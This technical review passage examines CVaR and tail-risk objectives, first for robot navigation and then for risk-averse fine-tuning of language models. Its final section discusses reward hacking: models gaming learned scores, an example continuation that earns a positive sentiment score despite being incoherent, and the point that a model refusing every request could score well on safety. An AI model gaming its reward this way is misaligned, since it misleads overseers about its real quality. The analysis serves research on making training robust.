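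The penalty may have no effect on training. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but the penalty is calculated from recorded costs, which don't depend on the weights. If the implementation follows the published description, the penalty only adds a constant to the loss of each batch.

### Results in simulation

The experiment uses a two-wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tasks. Each episode has 10 restricted areas, 10 obstacles and a goal. Their positions change at random between episodes but stay fixed during each one. The robot detects objects within three metres and should reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps. Each violation adds a random penalty between 0 and 1, so no single accident is far worse than the others.

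| Version | Goals reached in 100 test episodes | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss only | 239 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Penalty on the mean | 329 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| Penalty on CVaR, α = 0.1 | 448 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Penalty on CVaR, α = 0.05 | 448 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

With the CVaR penalty, the robot reached 87% more goals than with the quantile loss alone and 36% more than with the penalty on the mean. Its reported success rate of 100% is normalised, so it does not mean that every attempt succeeded. The designers also claim fewer collisions, but their results table has no separate count of collisions, and the violation cost is the same as without any penalty.

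The two CVaR versions have identical results, as expected if the penalty did not affect training. But then the version with a penalty on the mean should have behaved like them too, unless its training run differed by chance. The study's random seeds vary the test episodes, so they do not show how much the results depend on the training run.

The designers also plot the trade-off between risk loss and quantile loss. The CVaR versions have a lower risk loss and a moderately higher quantile loss than the version that penalizes the mean. The quantile loss measures how well the network predicts navigation costs, so the plot does not show how many goals the robot gives up to avoid a collision.

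### Choosing the level for a rare collision

Suppose a shortcut gives a robot 5 more points than a safe route worth 0, but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, which subtracts 1000 points. Nothing else varies. At any level α above 1 in 10,000, the shortcut's CVaR is 5 − 0.1/α, compared with 0 for the safe route.

| Level α | VaR of the shortcut | CVaR of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 |
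| 0.01 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.001 | 5 | −95 |

An agent that maximises CVaR avoids the shortcut only at levels below 0.02. The collision does not affect VaR at any of these levels, just as the rare disaster in option A did not.

In this example, maximising CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the collision penalty by 1/α and maximising the mean. A designer who wants the behaviour of the 5% CVaR could therefore raise the penalty from 1,000 to 20,000. The two approaches differ when ordinary results also vary. At α = 0.05, only one in 500 of the worst 5% of episodes involves a collision. The other 499 are ordinary bad runs, such as long detours, and the agent may increase CVaR more by shortening the detours than by avoiding the collision.

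A very low level can make a robot too cautious. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, argue that any level chosen in advance is likely to be wrong for unknown terrain. A cautious four-legged robot may be too slow on flat ground, while a risk-neutral one may fail on uneven ground. They train several policies at different levels, and a bandit algorithm tries them on the robot and gradually favours the one with the best results. The choice settles within two minutes. However, the bandit selects for the highest mean return, and two minutes of trials can show that a policy is slow or stumbles often, but not that it has a rare and fatal fault.

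The policy can also take the risk level as an input, so that the level can change during operation, as in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026). In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026), Zhang, Chang and colleagues object that a single CVaR level discards all the information above its quantile. Their robot judges each action by the least favourable set of weights on all the quantiles, and they report fewer collisions in simulation. However, the training targets become risk-neutral over time, so the learned quantiles describe a robot that goes on to maximise the mean, while the robot in operation acts more cautiously.

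### Collisions that are missing from the data

No level helps if the data contain no collisions. If each episode independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 episodes is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of seeing exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of seeing more than one is about 26%. An agent that relies on observed frequencies will therefore estimate the risk as zero in the first case, correctly in the second, and as at least twice its true size in the third. If the estimate is zero, the shortcut appears to be worth 5 at every level.

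A 95% chance of seeing the event at least once requires about 30,000 episodes. The 100 test episodes for QR-AVI would miss it 99% of the time. Kernel smoothing does not solve this problem, because it only adds probability near observed costs.

If the designer knows which conditions are dangerous, a simulator can produce them more often, as in Dynamic-QBRM and CeSoR. Near misses also provide information. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision when an obstacle is within 0.4 metres but applies a safety cost within 0.5 metres, so the robot receives a warning before it collides. This works only for accidents that have near misses, so a robot whose sensors cannot detect a glass door gets no warning before it hits one.

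### Chance and ignorance

The outcome of an action is uncertain partly because the world is random and partly because the agent does not know the probabilities. More data reduce only the agent's ignorance. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to this ignorance and the ordinary mean to chance. Their agent keeps a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible model is in light of the data. With known rewards, the backup is

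V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α( r(s, a) + γ E_θ[V(s′)] ),

where θ is a random model from the posterior and E_θ is the mean over next states in that model. At α = 0.05, the agent judges each action by the 5% of models in which it looks worst.

Suppose the agent at first considers every collision probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible for the shortcut and then records only safe trips.

| Safe trips | Observed collision frequency | Posterior mean | Average over the worst 5% of models |
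|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.98% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.04% |

After 100 trips, the agent values the shortcut at 5 − 39 = −34 and avoids it, although no collision has occurred. After 1,000 trips, it values the shortcut at about 1 and takes it. An agent that relied on the observed frequency would have taken the shortcut from the start. The result depends on the initial assumption, which is reasonable for a new robot but far too pessimistic for one with a long safety record elsewhere.

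Wang and Zhou prove that, for a fixed policy, this pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. It shrinks faster in the table because no collisions occur there. The agent therefore becomes risk-neutral as it learns. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the shortcut has a mean value of 4.9, so a well-informed agent will take it and collide about once in 10,000 episodes.

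An agent that maximises the 1% CVaR of the return will avoid the shortcut however much data it has, provided its model gives the collision roughly the right probability. Applying CVaR to the models protects against overconfidence early on, while applying it to the return protects against known dangers, so a designer concerned about both risks needs both methods. Neither method accounts for a hazard missing from the model's list of possible next states.

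### A risk objective or a limit on failure

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue for coherent risk measures in robotics. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover possible damage, and ask which rules for setting the deposit would be sensible. They add two axioms to the four that define coherence: combining two costs that always rise and fall together does not reduce the total risk, and two tasks with the same distribution of costs carry the same risk. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the mixtures of CVaRs at different levels.

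They illustrate how other measures can fail. Suppose one controller earns −1, −2, −3 or −4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another earns −2, −2, −3 or −4 under the same disturbances. The first is never worse. But a robot that maximises the mean minus the variance scores the first at −3.75 and the second at −3.44, so it chooses the second because its results vary less. They object to VaR because, as option A illustrates, at the 30% level it can favour a controller that loses 10 billion in a fifth of cases.

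The axioms do not settle how cautious a robot should be, because the mean and the worst case both satisfy all six. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car that must never crash, and so considers only the worst case, would never leave the garage. They also question whether the axioms about pooling make sense for low-level control, since a humanoid robot cannot, for example, treat keeping its torso upright and directing its gaze as independent tasks.

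The main alternative is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure, for example to one collision in 10,000 runs. Majumdar and Pavone accept that this suits yes-or-no events such as collisions. A designer or regulator can understand the limit without assigning a numerical penalty to a collision, and no gain in speed can justify exceeding it. But a chance constraint is closely related to VaR and, like VaR, ignores how severe the worst outcomes are. It treats a scratched bumper and an injured pedestrian alike if both count as collisions. Once the robot meets the limit, the constraint gives no reason to reduce the risk further, and if no policy can meet the limit, the constraint alone does not determine which policy to choose.

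A CVaR constraint requires the α-CVaR of the robot's safety margin to be at least zero. This keeps the probability of a negative margin at or below α and also takes the size of any shortfall into account. It is stricter than the chance constraint at the same level. For a normally distributed margin, a 5% CVaR of zero corresponds to a failure probability of about 2%.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, use such constraints for a robot in a moving crowd. At each step, the robot takes the permitted action closest to the one its policy proposes. They note that a fixed level can make the robot too cautious or leave it without any permitted action, so their policy learns to adjust the level. They aim to limit the probability of a collision at any time during the run, which is much more demanding than applying the same limit at each step. If a run has 1,000 steps and the total limit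 is 1%, dividing it equally allows only 0.001% per step. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how people move.

Constraints can make learning easier too. Zeng and Dixit maximise the mean return subject to a minimum CVaR, so good episodes contribute to training as well as bad ones. Their minimum follows a moving average of the policy's own VaR, which keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst returns during training but does not set a fixed safety standard. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) limits the expected cost instead of using CVaR, because a network that predicts whole distributions is more complex and the risk level needs tuning.

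### 500 trials on a physical robot

He et al. tested a CVaR constraint on hardware. Their algorithm, VIA, adds a running budget to the state, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, and learns quantiles of the safety cost. They trained it in a simulated arena with eight obstacles and compared it with six other algorithms, using five training seeds and ten fixed start-goal pairs.

| Algorithm | Safety constraint | Success | Collisions |
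|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7% | 15.0% |
| TD7 | None | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Mean cost | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| RCPO | Mean cost | 90.0% | 4.0% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% |

VIA did best, but the other two algorithms with CVaR constraints had more collisions than RCPO, which constrains only the mean. The choice of risk measure alone therefore does not explain the results. VIA also departs from its stated objective, because the weight on its safety penalty depends on the mean cost plus an estimate of the VaR, not on the CVaR.

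VIA worked better at lower levels of α. Its collision rate was 1.7% at α = 0.1, 10% at α = 0.5 and 12% at α = 0.9. The success rate rose as the collision rate fell, since a robot that collides does not reach its goal.

The safety cost is an imperfect measure of collisions. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. A robot that crashes immediately can therefore have a lower total cost than one that moves slowly past an obstacle without touching it, so the episodes in the upper tail of the cost distribution may not be the ones with collisions.

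He and colleagues then ran the policy on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation. In 500 trials, the robot reached the goal 90.0% of the time and collided 8.0% of the time, almost five times as often as in simulation. They attribute the lower success rate to difficulties such as sensor noise and delays in the robot's response to commands. They did not report success or collision rates for the other algorithms on the physical robot, so it is unclear from these trials whether the CVaR constraint helped there.

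They also checked how the policy would respond to small sensor errors. For each state, they computed the range of actions the network could produce and simulated nine of them. In simulation, 99.1% of states passed, compared with 99.2% on the physical robot. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins. However, the pass rate barely changed while collisions became much more frequent, so the check evidently missed some of their causes.

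The trials produced about 40 collisions, which is enough for a useful estimate of how often this robot crashes. But a fault that causes a crash once in 10,000 runs would go unnoticed in 95% of tests of this size.

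## Language models trained against their worst outputs

Rare failures matter more for a chatbot than for a single robot, because one model serves so many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times. Developers usually train these models to maximise an average score, but several research groups have tried optimising tail measures instead.

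### Tokens as actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the new token added. The reward is zero until the text is finished, when the model receives a single score for all of it.

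In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this score comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Standard RLHF maximises the mean of

G = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score and π_ref the reference model, a copy from before this training. The second term penalises drift away from the reference model. Its mean is β times the KL divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are.

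The environment adds no randomness, since the next state is certain once the model has chosen a token. All the uncertainty comes from the prompt and the model's sampling, so a designer has to decide which of them the tail should cover. Suppose 5% of prompts are hard, and every response to them scores −1. Responses to the other prompts score 0, except for 1% that score −10.

| Tail at the 5% level | Average score |
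|---|---|
| The hardest prompts | −1 |
| The worst responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | −1.95 |
| The worst prompt–response pairs | −2.71 |

A test on the hardest prompts misses every response that scores −10. The choice of prompts also matters, so *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail jointly by the model, the metric and the distribution of prompts.

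### A nested risk measure for each token

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, apply nested risk, with a risk measure ρ at every step, to individual tokens. Without discounting, their recursion is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + ρ(V(s′)), with V(s) = E[Q(s, a)],

where the policy draws the token a. Taken literally, this is the risk-neutral recursion. The next state s′ is certain, and ρ of a constant is that constant, while the choice of token, which is random, enters only through a mean. In the final loss, however, ρ does act on the choice of token.

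The loss extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. At each token, the policy maximises its advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each token z by exp(Q(s, z)/β) and rescales. Turned round, this gives

Q(s, z) = β log(π(z | s)/π_ref(z | s)) + a term that is the same for every token.

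The policy's own probabilities therefore reveal the values. The advantage of a token is its Q minus ρ of the Q-values of all possible next tokens, so the common term cancels. Adding up the advantages gives each response an implied score. Zhang and colleagues assume that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss is

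−log σ(u − δ), with

u = β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)),

δ = β D(y₂) − β D(y₁).

D(y) sums ρ(log(π_ref(z | s)/π(z | s))) over the positions in y, with z drawn from the reference model. Without δ, the loss is the DPO loss. If ρ is the mean, D is a sum of KL divergences and the loss is the same as in TDPO, an earlier token-level method.

Training lowers the loss by reducing D for the rejected response, but also by increasing it for the preferred response, y₁. A second version, Ra-DPO₂, removes the incentive to increase D(y₁) by treating it as fixed in the gradient. It also multiplies δ by an adjustable weight.

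The tail in this loss consists of large changes in token probabilities, not harmful texts. Suppose the reference model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the trained model gives them 0.995 and 0.005. The log ratios are −0.05 and 2.30, with a mean of 0.07. The highest 5% average 2.30 and the lowest 5% average −0.05, so the result depends heavily on which tail ρ selects. The sign changes in the derivation, so a lower-tail measure of value should become an upper-tail measure of these ratios. Zhang and colleagues use the same symbol for both measures and call the measure concave in one place and convex in another, so it is unclear which tail they mean.

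The experiments used GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews, and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH dataset of 170,000 dialogues. On the reviews, the method roughly matched or beat TDPO at ranking the preferred response higher, with less drift. On the dialogues, Ra-DPO₂ almost always had the best ranking accuracy and the least drift.

In AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model compared the responses with those of a 2023 version of GPT-4. After a correction for length, Ra-DPO₂ won 55.7% of comparisons, TDPO up to 53.0% and DPO 44.7%. Such small models are unlikely to outperform GPT-4, so the Pythia judge was probably unreliable. None of the three tests measured how often the models produce harmful text.

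### Tail objectives for whole responses

Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm, RA-RLHF, targets badly scored texts. In each round, the model writes one response to each prompt in a batch, and the algorithm eventually trains only on the prompt-response pairs with the lowest returns. These pairs therefore include both hard prompts and unlucky samples. As in CeSoR, training begins with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst α fraction to avoid blindness to success. Before this training, the model has also learned from positive or non-toxic examples.

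The main tests had GPT-2 continue film reviews positively and continue comments and web text without toxicity. Chaudhary and colleagues reported average scores on the worst prompts out of 5,000, so their tests measured the tail of the distribution over prompts. For reviews whose opening scored −2.5 or lower, the average sentiment score of the continuations was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with RA-RLHF. The toxicity scores also improved. However, the text became slightly less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

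The CVaR objective of Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, is

E over prompts x of CVaR_α(G(x, y)), with y drawn from the model.

The tail in this objective is the worst responses to each prompt, and every prompt counts equally. Liu and colleagues attribute the same objective to RA-RLHF, but RA-RLHF's published algorithm ranks the whole batch together. Liu and colleagues' own algorithm uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a small network that predicts the threshold η for each prompt and level.

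The level α is an input to the language model, so a user can change it without retraining. Liu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. They compared it with RA-RLHF models, each trained at a single level.

| Training | Safety, 20% CVaR | Safety, 80% CVaR | Sentiment, 20% CVaR | Sentiment, 80% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
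| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Level as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single adjustable model matches or slightly exceeds both specialists. On safety, the cautious RA-RLHF model is better at both test levels, so there is little reason to choose a high α. But the safety score does not measure helpfulness, and a model that refused every request might score well. There is a trade-off on sentiment, although the scores have standard deviations of around 0.2 across seeds.

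*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole distribution of learned harm scores, pooled across prompts and responses, with the reference model's. Training maximises helpfulness while requiring a minimum total reduction in harm score, summed over the quantiles where the new model scores lower. The resulting models were about as helpful as models trained with a limit on the mean harm score, and less harmful, including on HarmBench, whose prompts were not in the training data.

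This constraint does not penalise quantiles at which the new model is worse, because they count as zero. If the cost falls by 1 at every quantile up to 99% and rises by 100 in the worst 1%, the total reduction is 0.99, although the mean cost has risen. The risk-sensitive version gives more weight to the upper quantiles, which encourages improvement in the tail but still does not penalise higher costs there.

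*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tail objective to improve reasoning rather than to prevent harm. A rule-based program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If every answer to a question is wrong, the model learns nothing from it under GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's score with the average for that question. RiskPO adds up the scores for bundles of five questions, then gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring 20% of bundles and no weight to the highest-scoring 20%. The tail therefore consists mostly of bundles of hard questions, along with some that scored low because of unlucky answers.

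With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.65% on six sets of hard mathematics problems, compared with 43.87% for the best alternative and 40.41% for GRPO. On one of these sets, the 2024 AIME competition, it scored 33.3%, equivalent to 10 of 30 problems and two more than the best alternative. Without bundling, RiskPO's average on two easier sets fell from 68.25% to 65.80%.

### Bad outputs that the model rarely samples

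Zhang and colleagues' method learns from a fixed set of response pairs, but the methods for whole responses learn from text that the model produces during training. As training makes bad responses rarer, they appear in fewer batches, and training has less effect on them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a second language model to find them. The second model's target distribution is proportional to π(y | x) exp(−br(x, y)), where b is positive. This favours responses that score badly but are still fairly likely under the main model. Training then lowers the main model's probability of producing these responses while continuing to maximise its average score. The tail is again over responses to each prompt.

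In a small test, a model completed "This man is a" with only two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a swear word or similar term. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it, with almost the same average score. The new method needs about twice as many samples per update, so the researchers gave it half as many updates.

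Importance sampling, which Dynamic-QBRM uses, can also measure rare failures in language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that alters a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, samples from the altered model and reweights the results.

### Nested CVaR from human comparisons

Chen and colleagues extend their theory of nested CVaR to an agent that never sees a numerical reward. After each episode, a person compares the trajectory with a fixed benchmark trajectory. The agent keeps every reward function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one, along with a similar set of transition models. It then follows the policy with the highest nested CVaR under the most favourable combination. Over K episodes of H steps, its regret is at most of order

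√(KH³α^(−(H+1))) × (√(H D_P) + √(D_R/m)),

apart from logarithmic factors. D_P and D_R measure the complexity of the possible transition models and reward functions. The number m is the smallest slope of the curve that converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Where the curve is flat, people almost always choose the same trajectory, so their answers reveal little about how much better it is. With the curve σ and H = 8, 1/√m is about 55.

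Chen and colleagues mention chatbots as a motivation, but their bound is useless for a text of even 100 tokens, because the factor containing α exceeds 10⁶⁵ at α = 0.05. Their CVaR also applies to random next states, which text generation lacks, so the theory better fits a conversation, where the user's replies are unpredictable.

Comparisons may not capture nested risk. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with the same distribution of total reward but different nested CVaRs, so people who judge only the finished results would have no reason to prefer either.

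### When the score itself is wrong

The main objection to tail training is that a learned score is least reliable in the tail. Comparison data contain few examples of rare failures, so the reward model must extrapolate. Selecting the lowest-scoring responses also favors those whose scores are too low. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both standard normal. The worst 5% of responses by score then have an average score of −2.92 but an average true quality of only −1.46. Error accounts for the other half, so much of the training targets responses that are not especially bad.

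Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If the reward model gives a harmful response a good score, the response never enters the tail and training does not suppress it. A model can also learn to get good scores without writing well. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid. Their model continues the review by saying the acting "was fantastic and I loved", and this continuation received a positive sentiment score.

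Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that optimising a faulty score can fail even with a KL penalty. If the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not extremely rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high average scores while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not. CVaR gives some protection because a few hugely overrated responses can raise the mean without limit but barely affect the average of the lowest-scoring responses. It does not protect against a harmful response that receives an ordinary score.

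*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests averaging several reward models to reduce the errors they do not share, but describes how errors grow during training as an open problem. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to the policy's responses while still predicting people's choices. This should move more overrated responses into the low-reward tail.

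A third proposal, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), estimates the uncertainty of each score and adjusts the score's influence on training accordingly. This could hurt tail training, because if unusual responses have the most uncertain scores, giving those scores less weight would also reduce what the model learns from rare failures. RiskPO avoids learned scores, but only for tasks where a program can check the answer.

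Liu and colleagues accept that their scores are imperfect and that a model may exploit them, so they asked a separate language model to judge the safety of the responses. At the 20% level, the judge almost always preferred their model to the untrained one, so the gains do not depend entirely on the score used in training. The judge preferred an RA-RLHF model trained at exactly that level to theirs in 56.4% of comparisons, although the two models had nearly equal scores.

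They also suggest that people could rate several responses to each prompt and average the worst ratings. For a 20% tail, five responses per prompt might be enough. People would have to read about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.
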